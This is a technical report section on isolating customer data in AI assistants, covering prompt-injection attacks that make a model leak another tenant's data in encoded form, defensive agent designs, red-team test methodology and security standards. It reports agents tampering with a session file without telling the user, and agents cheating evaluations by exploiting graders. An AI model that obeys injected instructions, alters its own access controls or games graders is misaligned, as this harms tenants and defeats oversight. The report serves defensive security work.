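| Sage Copilot | Another customer, by accident | None reported | Assistant retrieved others' records | Taken offline for a fix |
| Dify, 2026 | Other tenants or outsiders | No | Missing access controls | New version |
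| Shared prompt caches | Other customers, by timing | Irrelevant | Reuse across customers | Separate cache per tenant |
| ChaosDB, 2021 | Another customer | No | Shared certificate and key | Feature disabled, keys replaced by customers |
| CosmosEscape, disclosed 2026 | Another customer | No | Weak code restrictions, universal key | Entry blocked, key eliminated |

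## Comparison with isolation enforced in code

Most of the leaks between customers came from missing or faulty separation in ordinary code, so isolation in code can fail too. But unlike a filter, it can keep Birch's data from ever reaching the model.

### The same attack with and without an access check

Suppose an Alder employee has found a wording that gets past the vendor's prompt filter and makes the model follow any instruction. The employee tells the model to find Birch's price and write it in a code that the response filter does not recognise.

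The table shows this attack on two versions of the assistant. Both keep all documents in one index and use the same model and filters, but one also has an access check, which limits the search to documents owned by the company in the user's verified login.

| Step | Filters only | Filters and an access check |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The identity provider confirms an Alder employee | The same |
| Prompt filter | The disguised request passes | The same |
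| Search | Ranks all documents and returns Birch's contract | Ranks only Alder's documents and returns Alder's contract |
| Prompt | Contains Birch's price of $40 | Contains nothing of Birch's |
| Model | Obeys the attacker and writes "$40" in code | Obeys the attacker but has no price to write, and may invent one |
| Response filter | Misses the coded price | Has no leak to catch |
| Outcome | Alder learns Birch's price | Alder learns nothing about Birch |

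The injection succeeds completely in both versions, but the access check does not depend on the wording of the question.

Arceo and Narsing made this comparison with their three invented tenants. With the access check, the search returned no forbidden passages for any of the 300 questions about other tenants' documents or any of the 90 manipulative prompts. Ninety prompts would be a small test of a filter, because a different wording might work. The access check's result instead depends on whether the login service assigns each user to the right tenant, every document has the right owner label, and the database applies the rule correctly.

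The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. The check has to run on the vendor's server, because an attacker who controls the program on their own device could make that program call an unchecked search instead. Moving the whole sequence of model and tool calls to the server added about three seconds per answer in these tests.

The check should also run before or during the ranking. Arceo and Narsing tested a database that ranked all tenants' passages first, kept five times as many as it needed, and then removed the forbidden ones. Nothing leaked, but in an index of 50,000 passages the search found only 0.2% of the permitted passages it should have returned, because nearly all the passages it kept belonged to other tenants.

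### Who chooses the tenant

Many tools take a customer's name or number as input, and the server checks that the user may see that customer's data. This check stops an Alder employee from getting Birch's data. But some people, such as the vendor's support staff, have access to several tenants. If one of them asks the assistant to summarise a ticket from Alder, an instruction hidden in the ticket could make the model request Birch's contract, and the server would approve the request.

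In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with data from a hotel management service. An AI agent worked for a user who had access to three hotels but was dealing with only one. In 41 trials, the user's message included a routine-sounding request to compare another hotel's figures. The agent requested the other hotel's data in 26 of these trials, and the server supplied it every time.

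The researchers then removed the hotel number from the tool's inputs, so the server took it from the session. In 56 trials, no request through the tool reached another hotel. In 12 of those trials, however, the agent used a command line to change or replace the file that recorded the session's hotel, and did not tell the user. The real service keeps permissions in a digitally signed token, and its server rejected every altered or unsigned token the researchers tried.

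In another test, the hotel number stayed in place and the agent was told never to fetch another hotel's data. This worked in all 33 trials, but with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 10%.

### Stronger separation

A developer who writes database queries by hand has to include a condition such as "owner = Alder" in each one. If 30 tools each read 20 tables, there are 600 places to forget it, and a query without the condition returns other tenants' data without raising an error. Row-level security moves the condition into the database, which adds it to every query.

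PostgreSQL and SQL Server offer this, but MySQL, which the hotel service uses, does not. The service therefore sends its queries through a single module that adds the condition, so developers cannot forget it. However, any code that bypasses the module can read every hotel's data. Baig and colleagues built a stronger version in which the database rejects queries that bypass the module, but they have tested it only on a local copy.

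An index per tenant removes the condition, because Alder's index contains no Birch documents. The orchestrator could still open the wrong index. Wiz also points out that separate indexes may run on the same machines, so their isolation depends on the cloud provider.

If the vendor trains a model on Birch's contract, only Birch should have access to that model, because an access check can withhold the contract but not what the model has learned from it.

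For tools, the equivalent is to run them with the user's own permissions. Roee Oz, an architect at Microsoft, advises developers to assume that a user who writes the right prompt can exploit anything the application can reach. When an Alder employee asks about an order, the tool should pass the employee's login token to the order system, which refuses requests for anything the employee could not open directly.

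Wiz decides which components tenants may share mainly by asking whether a component holds their data and how much control they have over it:

| Component | Wiz's rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Share | It holds no tenant's data and does not change during use |
| Model tuned only on the vendor's data | Share | The same |
| Model tuned on a tenant's data | Dedicate | It may reveal the data, and tenants could tamper with a shared model through its training |
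| Vendor's own training data | Keep from all tenants | It could help an attacker abuse the model |
| Index | Dedicate if it holds tenants' data or they can influence it | It could leak one tenant's data or let one tenant hijack another's answers |
| Conversation history and settings | Dedicate if the model can interact with them | A prompt might reach other tenants' records |
| Interfaces that other programs call | Usually share | Only the most sensitive services need the extra protection |
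| Databases, file scanners and systems that run code | Dedicate | They give an attacker more control than a simple text form |

Under these rules, Alder and Birch would share a model but have separate indexes. The vendor could also give each company its own copy of nearly everything, but this costs more and is harder to maintain. Wiz reserves it for extremely sensitive data and for services with highly complex interfaces, such as those that run customers' code. A vendor that isolates some customers better than others should tell its customers.

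### Designs that limit an injected model

Tenant isolation does not stop an attack that stays within one tenant's permissions, as EchoLeak did. Preventing such attacks requires limiting what a model can do after it reads untrusted text.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build such limits into an application:

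| Pattern | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The assistant cannot handle requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any data | An injection can change what a planned email contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can falsify its own answer |
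| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another, without tools, reads untrusted text | The second model's output may still contain an attacker's text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that handles the data without further planning | An injection can change the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The prompt can still influence which action the model chooses |

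All six make the assistant less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is necessary, because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can be reliably secure.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, add labels to the dual-model pattern. Their system, Microsoft's FIDES, records for every piece of data whether its source is trusted and who may read it. If *z* combines *x* and *y*, it counts as trusted only if both are trusted, and

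readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

so only people who may read both sources may read the result. If a summary combined Alder's contract with Birch's, no employee of either company could receive it.

Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. Another allows a message only if every recipient has permission to read its contents.

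Under these policies, an assistant that read one untrusted email would soon be unable to do anything useful. FIDES therefore gives the planning model a placeholder instead of the email's text. The planning model can pass the placeholder to a tool, or send a question about the text to a second model that has no tools.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used, with GPT-4o as the model. A basic assistant carried out 152 injected tasks. Once the researchers added policy checks, neither the basic assistant nor FIDES carried out any. FIDES without the checks carried out 21, so the security guarantee comes from the checks. The placeholders mainly help the assistant complete more of its work under them, though not in every setting:

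| Ordinary tasks completed, without attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic assistant, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic assistant with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Many of the failed banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policies are meant to prevent.

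The test used one prepared attack, which would be weak evidence for a filter but is better evidence here because the policy checks do not depend on the attack's wording. An injection can still falsify a summary, and someone who can observe which tools the assistant calls may learn a little about hidden data. FIDES also treats the user as trusted, so the vendor would still need an access check to stop an Alder employee who types the attack directly.

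In a follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave the planning model the policies so that it could plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, this version completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an assistant that needed approval for every consequential action.

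CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how a model without tools turns untrusted text into structured data, for example by extracting client names from an email. CaMeL tags this data, and its policies use the tags to restrict where the data can go. The plan cannot change in response to the data's contents, so CaMeL cannot do some tasks.

In later tests, CaMeL was very secure but used many tokens and often failed to complete ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, reports 20 successes in 13,935 attacks. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. In *AgentSys* (2026), no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. Protect AI's filter stopped 93% of attacks in the same comparison and completed 41% of tasks, so filters can also interfere with ordinary work.

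Newer designs have reduced some of these drawbacks. CapLite's own design stopped every attack with 17,100 tokens per task but, like CaMeL, completed only about 29% of tasks under attack. Three less strict designs completed 35 to 41% but let through between 214 and 676 attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a larger improvement on banking tasks, with a new design completing roughly twice as many attempts as CaMeL, which completed 18 of 48.

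Developers may be tempted to loosen a design that is too strict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that FIDES could not operate a computer properly because its planner never learned the result of a check, even a yes or no. The researchers let the planner read yes-or-no answers, but limited how often it could reuse a hidden value because enough answers can reveal any hidden text.

### Where isolation fails

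If an administrator mistakenly gives an Alder employee access to Birch's folder, an access check will still allow it. Bugs can also grant the wrong access when the permissions are correct. While developing the hotel service, Baig and colleagues found that their code accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could grant access to the same hotel.

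Coding faults are often just as small. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a gate that inspects an agent's actions before they run. The gate cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 4.3% to 0.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. It looked for recipients in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but the email tool called its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

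A query can also apply the right condition to one table and omit it from another. In the hotel service, bookings link to a shared register of guests. Of one type of link, 15.72% led to a record belonging to a different hotel. A query that restricted only the bookings would have disclosed those guests' names and telephone numbers.

Efforts to make a service faster can weaken its isolation. If a server reuses a database connection without resetting it, one customer may get the previous customer's permissions, much as ChatGPT's users received each other's cached data. To prevent this, the hotel service opens a new connection for every request. Opening a connection took 638 milliseconds in the researchers' tests, about 21 times as long as a typical query, partly because their network connection was slow. They now think resetting reused connections would be a better compromise.

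"Isolation drift" is Wiz's term for the gap that gradually develops between a design and the running system. Wiz recommends reviewing isolation before every major release and running automatic tests that try to break it.

Some content has to cross the boundary between tenants. The quotation that Birch sent to Alder can carry both companies' labels, and the vendor's manuals can stay in a shared index if only the vendor can edit them. If customers could add tips to the manuals, Alder could plant an instruction there for Birch's assistant. The access check would not block it, because Birch's employees are allowed to read the manuals.

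Alder could also email Birch. The message would be stored among Birch's own documents, so it would pass every ownership check. FIDES and similar designs address this attack, but *SPA* (2026) notes that when developers write a separate policy for each tool, security depends on every policy being correct and complete.

### What filters still contribute

A prompt filter may catch a planted email that the access check has to let through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker must then deceive both the filter and the main model. The filters in the LLMail-Inject contest caught most of the emails that would otherwise have succeeded. Blocked attempts can also alert the vendor.

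Filters can also reveal that isolation has failed. If the access check works, Birch's account number should never appear in a response to Alder, so a single match is strong evidence of a fault. The vendor could make faults easier to detect by putting an invented account number in each tenant's files and searching prompts and responses for other tenants' invented numbers. With 2,000 tenants, a list of these numbers would have 2,000 entries, far fewer than a list of every secret. The search would miss leaks that did not include an invented number, but it could run continuously with little overhead. AWS's *Security*, part of Amazon's guidance on generative AI, likewise recommends response filters for detecting violations, alongside minimal permissions for every component.

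Suppose a faulty update switches off the access check, and 500 ordinary questions from Alder retrieve Birch's data before anyone notices. A response filter that blocked 80% of the leaks would reduce them from 500 to 100. If each block also raised an alert, the vendor might find the fault after the first few alerts. Alder's employees would not be trying to evade the filter, so a fixed test on ordinary questions would predict its performance here much better than it would predict its resistance to an attacker.

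The hotel service uses a simple filter of this kind. It masks telephone numbers and email addresses in every tool result and reduces dates of birth to the year. No setting can turn it off. In a sample of 500 real records, it masked every telephone number. Guests' names stay visible because receptionists need them, so a failure elsewhere could still expose the names.

A vendor with good isolation can also use a more lenient filter. A missed attack no longer exposes Birch's data by itself, so the vendor can block only the most obvious attacks and have a person review doubtful cases. This would interrupt far fewer legitimate questions.

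## What evidence would justify relying on a filter

A vendor that relies on a filter alone to protect Birch's contract needs good evidence that the filter works. How strong the evidence must be depends on what the vendor wants to claim:

| Claim about the filter | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces attacks | Fewer attempts to read Birch's contract succeed with the filter than without it | The same attacks with the filter on and off |
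| It is an effective mitigation for a stated threat | An Alder employee with one account and 500 questions a month cannot learn Birch's prices | Failed attempts by adaptive attackers with at least those resources, and a tolerable false positive rate |
| It is a security boundary | Nobody with an Alder account can learn anything from Birch's files through the assistant | A reason to expect it to stop attacks that nobody has tried, and a commitment to repair every exception |

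A fixed test can support the claim that a filter reduces attacks, and most filters researchers have tested would pass one. To claim that a filter is an effective mitigation, the vendor has to state who the attacker is, what they can do and what counts as success. A claim such as "blocks 99% of attacks" omits all three. Anthropic's bounty programmes provide evidence for claims specified this way, but they cover questions about weapons rather than tenants' data.

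The boundary claim includes attacks that do not exist yet, so no number of failed attacks can establish it alone.

### A test with two tenants

The vendor can test its filter on a separate copy of the application that contains only data about invented companies. The testers give each company records that exist nowhere else, such as an account number, a contract price and a plan to close an office. They choose the values at random, so they know how often a guess would be right. If the price is a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $500, one guess has a 0.2% chance of being right.

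The planted records should look like ordinary business data, because a filter may detect an artificial string more easily than a real price. The filter's maker must not see the records beforehand. If the filter relies on a list of secrets, the program that would compile that list in production must also find the planted records.

The testers then switch off the access checks in this copy, because with the checks on, the attackers would fail however bad the filter was. A question from Alder can now retrieve Birch's documents, and only the filter protects them.

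Two further runs help interpret the result. The first turns off both the filter and the checks, and the attackers should succeed. If they fail, the model may be refusing the requests by itself. When Deep and colleagues attacked models without any added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one reply, so a short test on Claude could have made a useless filter look effective. The second run turns off only the filter, and the attackers should do no better than guessing. If they do better, the data is escaping by another path, such as a shared cache.

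To score the test, the testers ask each attacker at the end what Birch's records contain, and a separate program compares the answers with the true values. Because the program doesn't rely on the assistant's replies, it counts as leaks both a price that the model spelled backwards and one that the attacker worked out from a series of yes-or-no answers. Deep and colleagues, whose own scoring missed such leaks, suggest adding a language model that looks for reworded secrets, as long as attackers cannot influence it. This could help when an attacker has received a secret without recognising it.

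Partial knowledge should also count as a leak. The testers can ask attackers for the ten most likely prices. Such a list would include the right price 2% of the time by chance, so if it does in 20 of 100 trials, the filter is leaking. To test whether attackers can detect that a document exists, the testers can give a redundancy plan to a random half of 200 invented companies and ask the attackers which companies have one. Guessing would give about 100 right answers, and 120 or more would occur by luck less than 1% of the time.

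### Who should attack, and for how long

The attackers in a test should know how the filter works, so that the test measures the strength of the defence and not the attackers' ignorance. Nasr and colleagues take this principle from cryptography, where it dates from 1883. They distinguish attackers who have a complete copy of the system, those who receive its scores, and those who see only its output. Alder would normally see only output, but if Alder could download the vendor's filter, the testers should have a copy too.

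Attacks written for a particular system can be far more successful than existing ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment that tested a model's resistance rather than a filter's. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and their best new one 81%. They developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured success on others. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they had not been designed for.

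CAISI also repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each without changing them. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, because a model may respond differently to the same text. A test that tries each attack once will therefore miss some that work.

The attackers should include both people and current AI systems. CAISI has found AI agents cheating in its evaluations, sometimes by exploiting the way a grader worked. An agent asked to find Birch's price might look for the testers' answer file instead of attacking the filter. The testers should therefore keep the answers on another machine and, as Nasr and colleagues did, check by hand how each successful attack worked.

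It is not obvious when to stop testing a filter. Deep and colleagues warn that a test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds may greatly overestimate a defence, and two of the defences they broke lasted more than 240 rounds. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence's security is not comparable to that of cryptography if a cluster of processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

A vendor can set a minimum budget for testing the filter by estimating what the data is worth to an attacker. If Birch's prices would be worth $100,000 to Alder, a failed $5,000 attempt to extract them is weak evidence that Alder would give up. The published result should state the hours, queries and computing costs, so that customers can compare them with the resources of the attackers they worry about.

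The vendor has to repeat the test whenever the model or the filter changes. A new model may be able to decode messages that the old one could not, which would let attackers get past an unchanged filter. Testers can rerun old attacks to check that earlier repairs still work, but they also need time to invent new ones.

### What a run without leaks proves

Suppose that every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of causing a leak. The chance of no leaks in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

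(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about −ln 0.05, or 3. This gives a simple rule:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a filter prevents every leak in 15,000 attempts, the number Deep and colleagues reported, the upper bound on its leak rate is 3/15,000, or 1 in 5,000. Another 50,000 attempts of the same kind could still produce about 10 leaks. A vendor with 2,000 tenants would reach 50,000 attempts once each tenant had made 25.

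The vendor can also start from the risk it is willing to accept. An Alder employee who makes 500 attempts a month makes 6,000 a year. To keep the chance of a leak in that year below 1%, the vendor needs *p* below about 1 in 600,000. Demonstrating this would take about 1.8 million attempts without a leak.

These calculations assume independent attempts, but Deep and colleagues' attacker built each round on the most successful prompts so far. Its 15,000 attempts against the exact-match filter came from three campaigns of 5,000, so in some ways they were more like three long attempts. If each campaign counts as one trial, three failures give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, on the share of such campaigns that would succeed. Bringing that bound below 1% would take 299 failed campaigns, or about 1.5 million prompts.

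The way this filter works gives good reason to think it is more reliable than 63% suggests, at least at blocking exact copies. The number of attacks adds little to that case.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If none of 15,000 attempts asks the model to write in code, the test would miss an attack that does, even one that works every time. Deep and colleagues sent only single messages, so their count does not cover attacks that develop over a conversation. No formula gives the chance that somebody will invent a new kind of attack.

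If a test finds a leak, the developer can repair the filter and test it again, but the count of attacks without a leak has to restart from zero. The new test also needs attacks that the developer did not use for the repair. Otherwise, it may only show that the filter now blocks the attacks used to repair it.

### Legitimate requests that the filter blocks

A filter that blocks everything would pass any test for leaks, so the vendor has to measure false positives at the same settings it used in the attack tests.

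On a service with a million legitimate requests a day, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.5% blocks 5,000 of them. If there are also ten real attacks that day and the filter catches them all, only about one blocked request in 500 is an attack. Reviewing every blocked request at two minutes each would take 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people.

Small samples give only a rough estimate of how often a filter wrongly blocks requests. If it wrongly blocks 5 of 1,000 test requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. At a million requests a day, that is about 1,600 to 11,600 wrongly blocked requests daily.

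An average error rate can also hide a serious problem for one customer. Suppose Alder sends 10,000 of the million requests and, because it trades with many of the vendor's other tenants, all 5,000 mistakes affect its requests. The overall error rate is still 0.5%, but the filter is wrong on half of Alder's requests. The vendor should report the rate for each tenant and test requests that are likely to confuse the filter, such as a question about a quotation that Birch sent to Alder.

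### Bounties, outside testers and repairs

A vendor that tests its own filter has an interest in finding no weaknesses. Independent testers reduce this problem if they can choose their own attacks and publish the results.

A public bounty could keep the test going after release. It should pay for extracting a single record that belongs to an invented tenant, whereas Anthropic's programmes pay for universal jailbreaks. The prize should reflect what a real tenant's record would be worth to a competitor.

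Offering a bounty for bypasses of a filter does not make the filter a security boundary. Microsoft runs bounty programmes for many defence-in-depth features in Windows, but by default it does not issue security updates when someone bypasses one. The bounty helps Microsoft improve the feature in later versions, while customers rely on other protections.

A vendor that calls its filter a security boundary would have to treat every bypass as a vulnerability. Any vendor can promise to do this, so customers need evidence that theirs can keep the promise. The vendor could publish how many bypasses people reported, how much effort each took, and how quickly it fixed them.

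The quality of the repairs matters most. After each repair, outside testers could look for a variation of the blocked attack that still works. If they need only an hour, the maker has blocked one example and left the weakness in place. It would then have to issue updates constantly or quietly narrow its definition of a bypass. This is a realistic concern because, as Nasr and colleagues recall, researchers regularly broke published defences for image classifiers with variations on simple, known attacks.

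### What current standards require

Current standards cover parts of such a test, but the main ones set no maximum success rate for attacks and no minimum budget for attackers. The European standards body ETSI adopted its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. The standard applies to AI systems in general and distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

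OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard lists 191 testable requirements. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, level 2 to systems that serve customers or process personal data, and level 3 to high-value targets, critical infrastructure and regulated industries. The table compares ETSI's standard with *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, a pre-release version of one chapter of the OWASP standard.

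| Part of the test | ETSI | OWASP chapter, pre-release |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing before release | Required | Level 1 |
| Retesting after a model update | Recommended for major updates | Level 1 |
| Independent testers | Recommended | Not specified |
| Attacks designed to defeat the particular defence | Not specified | Level 3 |
| Measured false positive rate | Not specified | Level 2, for detectors of malicious input |
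| Published policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Required | Not specified |
| Maximum attack success rate | None | None |

OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least level 2. Under the pre-release chapter, the vendor's assistant could therefore meet that level even if nobody had designed an attack against its filter. An operator that relies on a filter to separate tenants would need the level 3 tests.

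ETSI requires a developer that identifies a threat it cannot resolve to tell the operator, and requires the operator to tell its users. If a supplier knows that its classifier will always miss some attacks, it should therefore tell the vendor, and the vendor should tell Alder and Birch. This could be awkward for suppliers of filters, because many customers would then ask what else protects their data.

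HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, also requires security assessments before an organisation deploys a new model or significantly changes the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. An annual test may be too infrequent for a filter that its maker retrains every few weeks.

In the United States, NIST is still developing detailed guidance. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST plans separate documents for language model assistants and agents, but by October 2026 it had released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. In January, the Federal Register (2026) published a request for public examples and recommendations that could help CAISI develop ways to assess the security of agents.

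NIST's existing advice is more general. Its AI Risk Management Framework, in the version on myctrl.tools, suggests simulating attacks to find where a system's actual performance differs from what was claimed, and documenting the range of test conditions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, NIST also wants developers to test new defences against unforeseen attacks. It acknowledges that developers lack reliable benchmarks and often test less rigorously because such testing is difficult and slow.

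### Whether conventional boundaries meet the same standard

Few conventional boundaries would meet this standard if a clean test were the only reason to trust them. Customers did not wait for 1.8 million failed attacks before trusting a cloud database, and a database with a flaw like ChaosDB would have failed the test anyway. A supplier of filters could therefore object that the standard is unfair. But conventional boundaries have other grounds for trust, which filters mostly lack.

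One ground is proof. For the access check, the vendor wants to establish that

for every user *u* and question *q*, each document *d* that the search returns satisfies owner(*d*) = tenant(*u*)

The argument is short because the search applies this condition whatever *q* contains. Few operators have a formal proof that the labels, logins and database code the condition depends on are correct, but they can test each of these separately without predicting what an attacker will write.

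For a classifier, the corresponding statement would be that no prompt produces a reply that reveals any of Birch's information. Nobody has a definition of "reveals" that a program can apply reliably to ordinary language. For some models, existing methods can prove the narrower claim that small changes to an input will not change the classification. The OWASP chapter includes these proofs at level 3 for safety-critical components, where the type of model allows them. Such proofs would not help much against an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt. NIST has said that extending formal verification to machine learning at a lower cost needs more research.

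Years of failed attacks can justify trust in a system even without a proof. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, but people rely on RSA encryption because decades of public effort have not produced a fast method. People could in principle come to trust a filter in the same way. Its maker would have to publish a fixed version, offer a large reward and see no successful attack for years. So far, attackers have usually needed between a few minutes and a few weeks to break a filter.

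Exposure also counts for less when a product keeps changing. Retraining a classifier may change its decision on any text, including text the old version handled correctly. Engineers update databases too, but they can identify which code an update affects and review it. A good record can also end suddenly, even in cryptography, as the undisclosed discoveries of December 2026 may yet show.

The last ground for trust is how fully flaws can be repaired. One repair can stop a whole class of attacks, as removing the signing key did after CosmosEscape. A database with several repaired flaws may therefore deserve more trust than a classifier with no known flaws, especially if few people have attacked the classifier.

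The objection does show that the vendor should run the same two-tenant test with the access checks switched on. If nobody has ever tried to reach Birch's documents from Alder's account, the vendor does not know whether every search applies the check, and its customers have little reason to assume it does.

### A narrow filter for known secrets

An exact-match filter deserves more trust than a classifier. Suppose the assistant's system prompt contains an access key of 40 random characters, and ordinary software blocks any reply that contains it. The vendor can prove that no reply will include the key verbatim, and if one ever does, an engineer can find and fix the bug.

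Microsoft's criteria for Windows include a category that would suit a filter, separate from boundaries and defence-in-depth features. It covers security features that should have no limitations by design, and Microsoft intends to repair flaws in them. BitLocker, for example, encrypts a disk so that nobody can obtain its data while the device is off. Such a feature may have a narrow goal. Windows Defender Application Control restricts which programs can run, and Microsoft excludes attacks that misuse a permitted program. A vendor could similarly commit to repairing every case in which a listed key appears in a reply, and state that the filter does not cover encoded keys.

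This would make the filter a dependable feature, but not a boundary around the key. To protect the key against every wording, the vendor would have to limit how much information can leave. Suppose the assistant may answer only with one of two fixed sentences, so each reply reveals at most one bit, and the vendor replaces the key after every 20 replies. If each of the key's 40 characters has 64 possible values, the key contains 240 bits. An attacker would learn at most 20 bits about any key and have no more than a 1 in 2²²⁰ chance of guessing it. This guarantee holds against any prompt if response times and other side effects reveal nothing. But it comes from the restricted replies and the changing key, not the exact-match filter, and an assistant with only two possible answers would have few uses.

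The same method would fail for Birch's price, which nine such replies could reveal, because the vendor cannot change Birch's contract every few questions.

Deep and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of keeping keys out of the prompt. The model can call a separate service that uses the key, so the model never receives the key and cannot reveal it.
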